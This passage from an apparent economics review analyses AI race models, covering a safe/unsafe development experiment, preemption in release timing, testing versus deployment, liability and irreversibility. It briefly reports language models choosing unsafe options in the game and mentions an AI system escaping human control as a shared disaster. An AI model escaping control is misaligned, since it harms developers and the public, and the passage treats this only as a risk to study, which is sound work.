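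Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to do so later. This association is significant in the simplest regression that includes it (0.291, p < 0.05) but only marginally significant in the fullest one.

None of these coefficients measures a causal effect, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, because the players produced the predictors themselves. A rival's last move may be a reply to the participant's move two rounds earlier. A lead is usually the result of past Unsafe choices, so people already inclined to choose Unsafe are overrepresented among the players in front. This raises the estimated effect of a lead and could hide a real effect of falling behind. The first-round choice may reflect a lasting disposition without affecting later choices. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give randomly chosen players a head start, or pair participants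 with a computer whose moves follow a random schedule.

The associations also explain little of what people did. Pham and colleagues trained a different kind of statistical model to predict each choice. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the weight the model placed on its predictors, but the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on Safe and on Unsafe choices) was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

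### The four-strategy model

Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model of the game to interpret these patterns. Three of its four strategies, Always Safe, Always Unsafe and Conditionally Safe, work as in the 2020 race. The fourth, Conditionally Antisocial Safe, chooses Unsafe in the first round and then copies the rival's last move. The researchers added it because many participants had started with Unsafe and then responded to their rival.

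When imitation follows payoffs closely, a different strategy dominates at each risk level.

| Maximum risk | Dominant strategy in the model | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices observed (from round two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always Unsafe | 99.2% | 64% |
| 60% | Conditionally Antisocial Safe | 98.0% | 56% |
| 90% | Conditionally Safe | 1.9% | 56% |

The predicted rates in the third column come from Pham and colleagues. At 60%, nearly all predicted choices are still Unsafe, because two Conditionally Antisocial Safe players open with Unsafe and then copy each other's Unsafe moves until the race ends. The predicted rate changes sharply only between 60% and 90%, where the experiment found no difference.

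The model fits much better when its players imitate less accurately. In the version above, the strength of imitation is 2, so a player has an 88% chance of copying someone who earns one unit more. When the chance of trying a random strategy is set at 5%, the best fit to the data has a strength of 0.01, so a player has only about a 65% chance of copying a rival who earns 60 units more. The predicted rates then resemble the observed ones, including the small gap between the two higher risk levels.

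This is limited support for the model. The four strategies were chosen after the data were seen, and the model was fitted to only three numbers, the median rate of Unsafe choices in each group. Noise also pulls the predicted rate towards 50%, which is not far from the observed 56% to 64%, whatever the incentives are. This happens because noise makes the four strategies more equally common, and each strategy has a mirror image with Safe and Unsafe swapped. The experiment fits the idea that people respond to their rivals, but gives little reason to trust the sharp thresholds between strategies.

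Pham and colleagues also had language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for the human participants. Individual people varied far more than separate runs of the same model. Describing the company's executive in the prompt as risk-averse or risk-seeking moved some models' rates by as much as 98 percentage points, so the figures may depend as much on the prompt's wording as on the incentives of the race.

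### One unsafe round is enough

Always Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a player who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who chooses Unsafe once ends with 9.5 steps against 9, wins the prize of 100 and earns 2.4 + 8 = 10.4 in round payoffs. One unsafe round in nine makes the risk of a setback 10%, so the expected payoff is 0.9 × 110.4, or about 99, compared with 59 if both players always choose Safe.

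The same calculation for other numbers of unsafe rounds, which does not appear in the paper, shows where the gain comes from.

| Unsafe rounds out of nine | Risk of a setback | Expected payoff against Always Safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 59 |
| 1 | 10% | 99 |
| 2 | 20% | 89 |
| 4 | 40% | 69 |
| 5 | 50% | 58 |
| 9 | 90% | 12 |

The first unsafe round turns a tie into a win, which is worth 50, while the risk it adds lowers the expected payoff by about 11. Each later unsafe round adds only 1.4 in round payoffs and another ten percentage points of risk. A penalty that grows in proportion to the amount of unsafe work therefore discourages a player from being unsafe throughout but does little to discourage the first unsafe round. That round would still be worth 98 if the maximum risk were raised to 100%.

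The careful player's payoff falls from 59 to 8.6 because they finish half a step behind. When any lead is enough to win the whole prize, a shorter delay does not reduce the loss from playing safe. Similarly, in the 2020 model, a delay of one round in a hundred was enough to lose the race. If the players shared the prize in proportion to their steps, playing one unsafe round would yield about 56, and the player would do better to stay safe.

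If one player chooses Unsafe in the first round and Safe from then on, a Conditionally Safe rival, who copies the other player's last move, plays Unsafe once and restores the tie. The first player's expected payoff is then 54, less than under mutual safety. This is why Conditionally Safe can withstand the other three strategies at a 90% maximum risk, where the paper identifies it as the only equilibrium.

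That result depends on considering only four strategies. If a player stays safe for four rounds and chooses Unsafe once in the fifth, there is a 20% chance that the race ends before the rival can respond. Against a Conditionally Safe rival, this earns about 61 when averaged over all possible race lengths, slightly more than the 59 from staying safe (again, not a calculation from the paper). Copying therefore deters unsafe choices less once the race might end at any moment.

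### How far the design reaches

A setback in this experiment wipes out the payoffs of the player who took the risk but leaves the rival's round payoffs intact, so players don't have to fear a disaster that somebody else causes. Only the leader can suffer a setback, so a player can also expect to earn more by losing than by winning. At a 90% maximum risk, a Conditionally Safe player who meets an Always Unsafe one trails by half a step for the whole race and collects 16.6 over nine rounds. The winner has a 90% chance of losing everything and can expect only 11.8. A real developer that had cut corners for almost the entire race would still risk accidents even if it came second.

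The round payoffs make Unsafe attractive even without a race. Unsafe always earns a player 1.4 more than Safe in that round, and two unsafe players earn twice as much per round as two safe ones, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would earn less. Mutual Unsafe play is worse than mutual Safe play only because of the setback risk at the end. A participant may therefore have chosen Unsafe because they feared falling behind or because they wanted the higher payoff.

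Fernández Domingos and Han cannot tell these motives apart, because every participant had a rival and played for the same prize. They varied the risk but not the competition. A control group whose members played alone, or for a prize that did not depend on who was ahead, would have shown how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. The Teesside project also aims to test sanctions, rewards and safety agreements, which players in this game did not have.

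The races were also short, averaging 9.6 rounds, and the £2 prize was small. A participant who fell behind had only a few rounds to catch up and could not build a reputation with the same rival in a later race.

Finally, a random clock ended each race, whereas in the 2020 model a race ends when somebody has taken enough steps. Unsafe development put a participant ahead but did not make the prize arrive sooner. The experiment can therefore show how people react to the danger of losing their place, but it attaches no penalty to the wait itself, which matters most to a developer deciding when a product is ready for release.

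## Choosing a release date when being first pays

In the races so far, a careful developer ended up with the same product as a fast one, only later and with a lower risk of a setback. A firm choosing a release date also gets a better product by waiting. But if it waits too long, a rival may release first. Economists call this a preemption game, and the standard version comes from Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*.

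### Leading, following and the preemption time

Fudenberg and Tirole's two firms can each adopt a new technology once, at a date of their choosing. Adoption gets cheaper as time passes, but the first firm to adopt gains more from it than the second. Each firm sees immediately when the other has adopted. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, restates the game in terms of three payoffs, which depend on the date t of the earliest adoption:

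- L(t) is the payoff from leading, when the firm adopts at t and its rival follows at whatever later date suits the rival best.
- F(t) is the payoff from following, when the rival adopts at t and the firm then picks its own best date.
- M(t) is the payoff when both adopt at t.

Early on, the technology is so expensive that a firm earns more by following than by leading. As the cost falls, the gap closes until the leader's payoff, L, equals the follower's payoff, F, at the preemption time. L keeps rising for a while after that, so a firm that was certain to be first would wait longer.

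Neither firm can be certain of that, so each keeps moving its planned date ahead of its rival's, as in the earlier example of the ten-month product, until they reach the preemption time. One firm adopts then and the other follows much later, but their payoffs are equal because adopting too early has used up the whole advantage of being first.

When firms can see and respond to each other's moves, a firm gains by jumping ahead because its beaten rival no longer has a reason to hurry, which leaves the leader alone in the market for longer. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) compares this model with an earlier one by Jennifer Reinganum, in which both firms commit to their dates at the start. In Reinganum's model, a firm gains little by jumping ahead, because its rival still adopts on the date it had fixed. The leader can therefore adopt at a date that suits it and keep the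 higher payoff.

A firm would earn more by leading slightly after the preemption time, so it moves at that time only if any hesitation would let its rival lead first. Steg checked this by letting firms act only at fixed intervals and then shortening the intervals. In the limit, the earliest adoption comes at the preemption time, and each firm is equally likely to lead.

### The release date of a single firm

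Qi applies this game to the release of AI systems. The preprint has not been peer reviewed and describes itself as "preliminary and incomplete". Several of its claims don't follow from its equations, but the basic set-up is still useful because it is simple enough to solve by hand.

A system developed for a time t has quality $1-e^{-gt}$, which starts at zero and approaches 1, with g setting the speed. A firm that releases at t earns a one-off payoff equal to the quality at that date, discounted at the rate r and multiplied by its share of the market. A firm without rivals has the whole market, so it maximises

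$$V(t)=e^{-rt}\,(1-e^{-gt})$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $g e^{-gt}=r(1-e^{-gt})$. The left side is what the product gains in quality by waiting a moment longer, and the right side is what discounting takes away. Solving for t gives the single firm's release date:

$$t_M=\frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{g+r}{r}$$

With g = 1 and r = 0.1, the firm waits ln 11, or about 2.40 time units, which is almost two years and five months if a unit is a year. The product then has a quality of 0.91 and a discounted value of 0.715. A more impatient firm would release sooner.

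### The release date with a rival

Now add a second firm with the same technology. The first to release gets a share a of the market, which is more than half, and the other gets 1 − a. If they release together, they get half each. Once the leader has released, the follower cannot change its share, so it waits for the date that a single firm would choose. The preemption time t* is therefore the date at which

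$$a\,V(t^*)=(1-a)\,V(t_M)$$

If the first mover gets 60%, following is worth 0.4 × 0.715, or 0.286. Leading is worth the same when V reaches 0.477, at about t = 0.72. The table repeats the calculation for other shares, with g = 1 and r = 0.1. The preprint does not contain these figures.

| First mover's share (a) | Leader releases at | Quality of the leader's product | Follower releases at | Payoff of each firm |
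|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1.67 | 0.81 | 2.40 | 0.350 |
| 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 2.40 | 0.322 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 2.40 | 0.286 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 2.40 | 0.179 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2.40 | 0.072 |

If both firms waited until 2.40 and split the market, each would get 0.358. With a = 0.75 they get half of that. If time is measured in years, the leader releases its product after about three and a half months, but with no rival it would have developed the product for more than two years.

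Most of the damage comes from the first few percentage points of advantage. Going from an even split to 51% brings the leader's release forward by 0.73, while going from 75% to 90% brings it forward by only 0.20, because little time is left to cut by then.

### Do both firms release at once?

Qi states that both firms release at the preemption time, but the equation that defines this time assumes that the follower waits until 2.40. With a = 0.6, two firms that both release at 0.72 get 0.238 each. A firm that expects the other to release then would do better to wait until 2.40 and get 0.286. The same holds for any advantage (a > 1/2), because a joint release at t* is worth only 1/(2a) times as much as following. An earlier lemma in the preprint rules out equilibria in which both firms release on the same date before $t_M$, and the proof mentions only in passing that some randomising must "handle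 the simultaneous case".

In the standard construction, one firm leads and the other follows. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) studies products that improve with waiting, as Qi's do. In its preemption equilibrium, both firms try to enter at the preemption time, one succeeds at random, and the other enters a fixed time later.

Qi predicts that AI releases should cluster, but the two-firm model, solved correctly, predicts a long gap between them. Qi cites November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models, as "the most striking confirmation" of clustering. The preprint puts these releases within six days, although the dates listed run from 12 to 24 November.

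*Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) shows that two firms never invest at the same time in equilibrium, but with three or more firms, investments can cluster. If the race to be second is intense, the second investment comes early. A firm that wanted the market to itself would have to invest even earlier, at a higher cost. If being alone pays little more than sharing with one rival, no firm does this, and the first two investments come together. A cluster in this model therefore indicates that being first is worth only slightly more than being second, which is nearly the opposite of Qi's interpretation.

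Another of Qi's examples fits the model badly. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared an internal "Code Red" and moved staff and resources to speed up the response. In the model, a firm that has been beaten stops hurrying. Real developers release one version after another, so a firm that has lost one round is already competing in the next. I expect a sequence of releases to keep followers under more pressure than Qi's single-release game does.

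### How much a very short lead is worth

Fudenberg and Tirole found that firms can avoid the rush if the gain from preemption is small enough, because a late joint adoption that suits both firms is then also an equilibrium. In Qi's model, late joint release is never an equilibrium, however small the advantage of being first. Two firms that plan to release together at 2.40 each expect half of the market, but either can raise its share to *a* by releasing a minute earlier.

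The two models differ in what a firm gains by moving a minute before its rival. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, a firm that sees its rival adopt close to the late date adopts immediately too, so both earn the same. In Qi's model, the firm that moves second permanently loses part of its share, even if it follows within the hour.

The leader's advantage could instead build up gradually. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, use an example in which the leader's share is $1-\tfrac12 e^{-d/2}$ after a lead of d. It starts at one half and reaches 70% after one time unit. Putting this share into the release example, which neither paper does, gives two equilibria. In one, the leader releases at 0.47, the follower releases early, at 0.98, because it now loses customers by waiting, and each gets a payoff of 0.22. In the other, both wait until 2.40 and each gets 0.36.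 Neither gains by releasing earlier, because its rival would respond before the lead was worth much. According to Smirnov and Wait, Fudenberg and Tirole considered it natural to expect the outcome that is better for both firms. Whether AI developers are trapped in a rush may therefore depend on how fast customers become locked in as well as on how many do.

Qi's fixed market shares also don't depend on quality. With a = 0.6, the follower's product has quality 0.91 and the leader's has 0.51, yet the leader keeps 60% of the market. In Dutta and colleagues' model, profits depend on the difference in quality. When customers differ enough in how much they care about quality, the later and better product earns more. Neither firm then rushes, and the leader releases at the date it likes best.

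Qi finds that more competitors bring the release forward, and calls this a "concentration paradox" because it sets competition policy against safety. With a = 0.6, the leader releases at 0.72 with two firms, 0.28 with three and 0.13 with five. This result depends on assuming that the leader keeps its 60% while more followers divide the rest. The preemption time depends only on the ratio of the leader's share to a follower's, so if newcomers took customers from every firm in proportion, the date would not change.

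Qi also claims that a firm that develops faster than its rival races harder. The claim comes from equating the faster firm's payoff from leading with the slower firm's payoff from following, a comparison that neither firm would make. When each firm compares its own two payoffs, a rival that develops at half the speed (g = 0.5) would not want to lead before about 1.14. The faster firm, at least if it knows that it is faster, can wait until just before then instead of releasing at 0.72.

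### Two reasons for releasing too early

So far, the release dates reflect only what firms earn. Qi adds a harm to the public from each release, equal to $\lambda(1-q)^2$, where q is the quality of the product and λ is the weight on harm. A social planner, who counts half the market value of each release minus its harm, would choose the date that maximises

$$e^{-rt}\left[\frac{q(t)}{2}-\lambda\,(1-q(t))^2\right]$$

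With λ = 1, that date is ln 14, or about 2.64. A firm without rivals releases at 2.40 because it ignores the harm. A firm with a rival and a = 0.6 may release at 0.72, which is 1.68 earlier than a firm without rivals, because it fears being second. Choi and colleagues also find that competition can make firms deploy too early even when their joint interests match society's.

In Qi's figures, ignoring the harm lowers the value to society only slightly, from 0.705 if both firms release at 2.64 to 0.702 if both release at 2.40. For a = 0.7, Qi puts the value without regulation at −0.587, but that assumes both firms release at the preemption time. If only one does and the other waits until 2.40, the value is about 0.06. Preemption still accounts for nearly all of the loss, but the loss is about half as large as Qi reports.

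This division depends on the weight given to harm. With λ = 10, the planner would wait until 3.29, and society's loss from releasing at 2.40 would be 0.09 instead of 0.003. The division also depends on the assumption that a more developed system is always safer. That is reasonable for bugs and unreliable answers, but it may well be wrong for dangerous capabilities, because a more developed system can also do more damage.

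### Taxes and minimum standards

The usual remedy when a firm ignores the harm it does to others is a tax equal to that harm. Qi charges each firm $\lambda(1-q)^2$, scaled by its market share, when it releases. A firm without rivals then waits until 2.54. Qi reports that it waits until 2.64, the planner's date. The taxed firm releases earlier than that because it weighs the harm of each release against all of the market value, while the planner weighs it against half. Doubling the tax makes the two dates match.

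The table compares the outcomes for a = 0.6 and λ = 1, again calculated from Qi's equations, with the follower waiting until its own best date.

| Rule | Leader releases at | Follower releases at | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 2.40 | 0.37 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 1.05 | 2.54 | 0.53 |
| Tax of twice the harm | 1.22 | 2.64 | 0.59 |
| Minimum quality of 0.93 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0.71 |

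The doubled tax makes the follower, which has no rival left to preempt it, release exactly when the planner would like. The leader waits longer than before, since the tax is heaviest on unfinished products, but it still waits less than half as long as the planner would. The tax lowers the value of an early product but doesn't change how the market is split, so a firm that pays for all the harm it causes still prefers 60% of the market to 40%.

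A regulator could raise the tax above the harm until the leader also waited. In this example, the tax would have to exceed seventy times the harm, and the follower would then delay its release until about 3.8, long after the planner would want it.

A minimum standard forbids any release below a given quality. A requirement to pass specified safety tests works the same way if passing them tracks how safe the system is. If the standard is 0.93, neither firm can release before 2.64. By then, a firm loses more by waiting than it gains, so both release then. The standard removes the harm from haste because a firm can no longer get ahead by releasing a worse product. A mandatory waiting period doesn't do this because it restricts when firms can release without requiring any level of quality.

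Weak standards are less reliable than Qi suggests. The preprint claims that any standard between the quality at the preemption time and the planner's level improves on having none, but this assumes that both products would be poor without a standard. With a = 0.75, one firm releases at t = 0.28 with a quality of 0.25, and the other at 2.40 with 0.91. A standard of 0.39, which a product reaches at 0.5, may lead both to release then, because half of the market at that date is worth 0.187 to each, while following later is worth only 0.179. The leader's quality rises from 0.25 to 0.39, but the follower's falls from 0.91 to 0.39, and the value to society falls from −0.08 to −0.33. If one firm still released just ahead of the other at 0.5, the other would wait until 2.40 and the standard would help.

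The regulator must also be able to measure quality. The European Union's AI Act requires assessments of high-risk systems before they reach the market, but Qi points out that the EU has repeatedly missed its deadlines for the technical standards behind those assessments. A standard that nobody can define precisely may only delay releases, and firms can release earlier in places where it doesn't apply.

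Regulators can also reduce the advantage of being first. *Regulation and Preemptive Technology Adoption* (Riordan, 1992) found that price and entry regulation often slows adoption beneficially by making preemption less attractive. In Qi's example, cutting the first mover's share from 75% to 60% moves the leader's release from 0.28 to 0.72. At the original share, a tax equal to the harm would move it to 0.70. Rules that made it easier for customers to switch between AI systems might also reduce the first mover's advantage. Riordan also found that regulation can sometimes change which firm adopts first, slowing one firm's adoption and speeding up the other's.

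## One more period of testing before deployment

In Qi's release game, a developer that waits ends up with a better product. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a developer that waits only learns more about whether the product is safe, which it could also learn by deploying or by watching a rival deploy first.

### Deploying now or testing first

Each of two firms has a finished AI system, which is unsafe with probability λ. A firm with a safe system and the market to itself earns 1 per period. An unsafe system always causes a disaster in the period the firm introduces it, and the firm pays a liability L instead of earning a profit. A firm that deploys in the first period therefore knows by the end of that period whether its system is safe. If the system is unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays nothing more.

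A firm that waits runs a test, which detects an unsafe system with probability β, and deploys in the second period only if the test finds nothing. With δ as the weight of the second period relative to the first, a firm without rivals gains the following by deploying now instead of testing:

$$E_s+\delta\lambda(1-\beta)L,\qquad E_s=(1-\lambda)-\lambda L$$

$E_s$ is the expected profit from the first period alone. The other term is the liability the firm avoids in the second period because deployment reveals flaws that the test would have missed. Choi and colleagues focus on cases where $E_s$ is negative, since otherwise the two firms earn the most together by deploying immediately. In these cases, waiting saves a lone firm money if the test is reliable, so any cost of delay must come from the rival.

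When both firms are in the market, they split the profits and the liability evenly. If only one deployed in the first period and its system proved safe, it keeps a share k of the market in the second, which is more than half, and a latecomer gets 1 − k. The risks of the two systems are also correlated, because developers build many AI products on the same few underlying models and may inherit the same flaws. The correlation ρ runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), and both systems are safe with probability

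$$\mu_{SS}=(1-\lambda)^2+\rho\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

### When the test is perfect

Suppose the test catches every unsafe system. A firm then gains $E_s+E_p$ by deploying in the first period if its rival waits, and $\tfrac12E_s+E_p$ if its rival deploys too, where

$$E_p=\delta\,\mu_{SS}\,(k-\tfrac12)$$

The gain from preemption, $E_p$, arises only when both systems turn out to be safe, because otherwise there is no latecomer to take customers from. The expected loss $E_s$ halves when the rival also deploys, because the two firms share it.

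A perfect test reveals everything that deployment would, so the firms earn the most in total if both wait. Both wait if $E_p$ is less than half the size of the expected loss. If $E_p$ exceeds the size of the expected loss, each firm deploys whatever the other does, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. Between these two limits, both waiting and both deploying are equilibria.

Suppose a system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, the profit and the liability are each 100, all periods are weighted equally, and the first mover keeps 80% of the market. The expected first-period profit is then −10. The formulas come from the paper, but the figures are illustrative.

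| Payoff of a firm that | Independent systems (ρ = 0) | Similar systems (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| waits, as its rival does | 34.9 | 25.0 |
| deploys while its rival waits | 31.0 | 27.0 |
| waits while its rival deploys | 28.8 | 13.0 |
| deploys, as its rival does | 29.9 | 20.0 |

When the two firms' systems are similar, a firm gets a higher payoff by deploying than by waiting, whether its rival waits (27.0 against 25.0) or deploys (20.0 against 13.0). Both therefore deploy and get 20.0 each, although each would get 25.0 if both waited.

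With independent systems, a firm wants to do whatever its rival does. Choi and colleagues call the equilibrium in which both deploy a race driven by "fear of missing out", since each firm deploys only because it expects the other to. Waiting is risk-dominant in this example, because a firm loses 3.9 by deploying while its rival waits and only 1.1 by waiting while its rival deploys. But deploying becomes risk-dominant once the correlation between the systems exceeds about 0.19, and above about 0.53 deploying is better whatever the rival does.

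The fear of missing out depends on how the firms share liability. If both firms deploy unsafe systems, each pays L/2 because each has half the customers. This split suits harms that grow with the number of users. If a failure did the same damage regardless of how many customers the firm had, each would owe the full L, and a rival's deployment would discourage a firm from deploying instead of encouraging it. In the example with similar systems, only one firm would then deploy.

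### When the technologies are identical

At a correlation of 1, both systems are safe or both are unsafe, so one firm's deployment tells the other everything it needs to know. A firm whose rival deploys can wait at no risk, as long as it is content with the latecomer's share. With a liability of 1 and equally weighted periods, joining the rival pays $(1-\lambda)-\lambda/2$ and waiting pays $(1-k)(1-\lambda)$. Joining is better when

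$$\lambda<\frac{2k}{2k+1}$$

which is 62% for a first-mover share of 80% and 52% for a share of 55%.

For the two firms together, deploying at once is better than waiting when $1-\lambda$ exceeds $\lambda\beta^2$. When tests are weak, the firms learn more by deploying than by testing. The test's precision, $\beta$, is squared because each firm keeps its result to itself, so an unsafe technology stays off the market only if both tests detect the flaw.

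This can produce the opposite of a race, because each firm would like to learn from the other's deployment. Suppose the risk is 60%, the test detects 70% of unsafe systems, the first mover keeps 55%, and profit and liability are again 100. If both firms deploy at once, each expects 10.0. If both wait, each expects 4.7. If only one deploys, it expects 2.0 and its rival 18.0. Waiting is better whatever the other firm does, so both wait and earn less than half of what they would if both deployed. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

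Sharing test results would remove the problem in this example. If both firms waited and told each other what they found, they would detect a flaw 91% of the time instead of 49%. Each would expect a payoff of 17.3, more than from deploying at once. The calculation assumes that the results are honest and that the two tests miss flaws independently. Independence is doubtful if both firms use the same evaluation methods.

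At somewhat lower risks, one firm deploys and the other watches. If their technologies are identical, the pair loses nothing when the second firm waits, since a second deployment would reveal nothing new.

### How the outcome changes as the risk rises

For the general case, Choi and colleagues set the liability equal to the profit from a safe system and weight the periods equally. A single period's expected profit is then negative when the risk is above 50%. Above that level, the distortion is premature deployment until the risk reaches 2k/(2k + 1), the value from the case of identical technologies. It is then insufficient entry until the risk reaches √3 − 1, or about 73%, where the distortion disappears.

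| First mover's share | Race to the bottom possible | Insufficient entry possible | No distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50–55% | 55–73% | above 73% |
| 80% | 50–62% | 62–73% | above 73% |
| 95% | 50–66% | 66–73% | above 73% |

When the risk is just above 50%, a firm loses little by deploying early, so it accepts the risk for a larger market share. At higher risks, each firm would rather let its rival take the loss, even when the pair would gain if both deployed. Above 73%, neither firm deploys in the first period, and they could not do better by coordinating.

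Within each range, the distortion occurs only for some combinations of test precision and correlation. Choi and colleagues also assume that when there are two equilibria, the firms settle on the one that is better for both. Without that assumption, races driven by fear of missing out occur well beyond the first range, even between firms with independent technologies.

### Similar technologies and better tests

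Similarity between firms' systems encourages premature deployment because preempting a rival benefits a firm only if the rival's system is safe too, which is more likely when the systems are alike. If each system has a 55% risk of being unsafe, a firm whose system is safe has a 45% chance that its rival's system is also safe when the two are independent, and an 89% chance when their correlation is 0.8.

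Similarity also makes a rival's experience more informative, which favours waiting. Suppose a firm's own test, with a detection rate of 70%, has found nothing, but its rival has just had a disaster. The firm should put its own risk at 35% if the correlation is 0.2, and at 75% if it is 0.8. With a liability equal to the profit, it would still deploy in the first case but stay out in the second. Only at the higher correlation can it free-ride on what its rival learns. Greater similarity therefore makes races more likely in the lower range of risk, and in the middle range it mostly makes insufficient entry more likely.

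Insufficient entry can happen even without correlation. If the first mover has little advantage and the risk is above 50%, a firm that waits will probably see its rival withdraw and can then have the market to itself.

The effect of a better test is less obvious. The figures below are also calculated from the paper's formulas, with the risk still at 55%, the share still at 80% and the correlation set to 0.4.

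| Test detects | Each firm's payoff if both deploy | Each firm's payoff if both wait | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24.9 | 19.7 | Both deploy |
| 95% | 24.9 | 27.2 | Both deploy |
| 100% | 24.9 | 29.9 | Both deploy, or both wait |

With the 80% test, both firms deploy, and that is also best for the pair. With the 95% test, waiting together would be better, but a firm that deploys alone gets 28.8, so neither waits. With a perfect test, neither would deploy alone. The firms are certain to race when the test's detection rate is between about 91% and 98%. Improving a mediocre test can create a race because waiting together becomes better for the pair while each firm still gains by deploying alone. Improving the test further can end the race by removing that gain. If the first-mover advantage is very large relative to the risk, even a perfect test doesn't end the race.

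Choi and colleagues also let competition lower the firms' profits and raise consumers' gains. This reduces every incentive to deploy early, but it reduces the firms' joint incentive more than each firm's own, which widens the zone where they race to the bottom.

### Liability and what it leaves undone

Choi and colleagues propose two steps for policy. The first is to set liability at

$$L=\frac{D}{1+C}$$

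where D is the harm of a disaster to society and C is what consumers gain from a safe system beyond the firm's profit of 1. A firm does not receive the consumers' gain, so making it pay for the entire harm would make it too cautious. If consumers gain as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay half the harm.

At this level of liability, what is best for the two firms together is also best for society, but the firms still compete. In the example with similar systems, a liability of 100 is right for a harm of 200 if C is also 100, yet both firms still deploy. The second step is to weaken the first-mover advantage or make the technologies less alike. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open models, which give customers alternatives to the leader's product, and giving academic researchers access to computing power and data. In the example, the first mover's share would have to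 fall from 80% to below about 75% for waiting to be an equilibrium, and to below about 62% for waiting to be better whatever the rival does. Since governments may be unable to change market structure this much, Choi and colleagues also defend direct rules based on risk assessment, such as the EU's AI Act.

Raising the liability above this level would also work in the example. A liability of 104 makes waiting an equilibrium, and one of 126 makes waiting better whatever the rival does. The increase is far smaller than the one the tax in Qi's release game would need, because early deployment already loses money here. With a perfect test, a firm that waits pays nothing extra when the liability is higher.

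Society wants both firms to wait only if the harm is large and the second period does not count for much more than the first. In the example with the 70% test, society prefers the delay once the true harm is more than about 36% above the harm for which a liability of 100 would be right. That society can prefer delay also changes how to interpret insufficient entry, which Choi and colleagues mostly measure against the firms' profits.

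Liability influences a developer only through what it expects to pay. If the firms in the example put the risk at 45% instead of 55%, their expected first-period profit would be +10 instead of −10, and they would deploy at once even without a rival. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint about a single developer, studies what happens when the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk. A tax on actual harm works if they agree, but an optimistic developer expects to pay too little. A tax on expected harm can correct for this only if the regulator knows the developer's beliefs, which the developer has a reason to misreport. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend approval in two stages, which does not require this knowledge. The regulator first either permits full release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. If there is a trial,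 the regulator uses the results to decide between wider release and withdrawal. Applying such a rule to both firms in Choi and colleagues' model would also stop them from preempting each other.

### If a firm cannot take its system back

All of these results assume that deployment is reversible, meaning that an unsafe system's flaw appears within one period, the firm withdraws the system, and the harm stops. If a flaw took years to appear, a rival's first period would be much less informative, and one period without a visible flaw would no longer prove that a system was safe.

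Choi and colleagues note that if a firm could not withdraw its system, deploying would lose its value as a source of information, because the firm could not act on what it learned. They leave the two-firm version unsolved, but it can be worked out for the example with similar systems. If the developer of an unsafe system bears the liability in both periods, deploying alone yields about −27 and deploying together yields −10 each, so both firms wait and neither races. If the liability ended after the first period but the harm continued, the firms would race as before and the public would be harmed for twice as long.

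The best course for society depends on how it learns about the harm. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024 manuscript, final version 2025), the economist Joshua Gans considers a planner who chooses how widely people adopt AI in each of two periods. In what Gans calls learning by doing, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of people who adopt AI in the first period. The planner's choices follow from Gans's payoffs if the benefit is 100 per period, the damage is 200 if AI is harmful, and the two periods are weighted equally.

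| Chance that AI is harmful | Adoption in the first period if reversible | If irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 75% |
| 52% | 100% | 46% |
| 55% | 100% | 0% |

Without the chance to learn, the planner would adopt fully at a 40% risk and not at all at 52% or 55%. With learning, if adoption is reversible, the planner adopts fully at all three risks because the information is worth one period of losses. If adoption is irreversible, the planner holds back at 40% to limit the permanent damage, adopts partly at 52% because some adoption is needed to learn anything, and does not adopt at 55%.

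Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which time and research reveal the harm without any adoption. Waiting is then the natural way to learn, and irreversibility can only slow adoption. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) let society learn about the risks over time and find that adoption should be gradual. In Choi and colleagues' model, the test is a form of lab learning and the rival's deployment is a form of learning by doing, so delay can be either too short or too long.

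Guerreiro and colleagues find that when release is irreversible, the planner releases the system to everyone or to no one. In their model, a trial with more users is more likely to produce information, and the best trial size depends on how the future value of that information compares with the harm done in the meantime. They model irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, so the information has no value. In Gans's model, partial adoption is still useful because the planner can expand adoption later, though not reduce it.

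Developers can make some releases reversible by keeping them small and under their own control. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, an April 2026 restricted release of its Claude Mythos model meant to gather information about risks before wider deployment. Supporting open-weight models may weaken the first-mover advantage, as Choi and colleagues hope, but these models are the hardest to take back. Anyone can download their trained parameters, and a developer that later finds a flaw cannot withdraw the copies.

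## Deployment when a disaster would hit every rival

In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm that stays out of the market loses nothing when its rival's system fails. That assumption suits a faulty product, but not a system that escapes human control, which would also harm developers that had held back. Tan studies two states or firms competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any cognitive work a human can, when a disaster would harm both equally. Tan claims that the prospect of a larger disaster does not slow the race in this case.

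### Two thresholds for deployment

After t years of research, a system in this model is safe with probability

$$p=1-e^{-kt}$$

where k sets how quickly research pays off. With k at 0.2, the chance reaches 50% after about three and a half years and 90% after eleven and a half.

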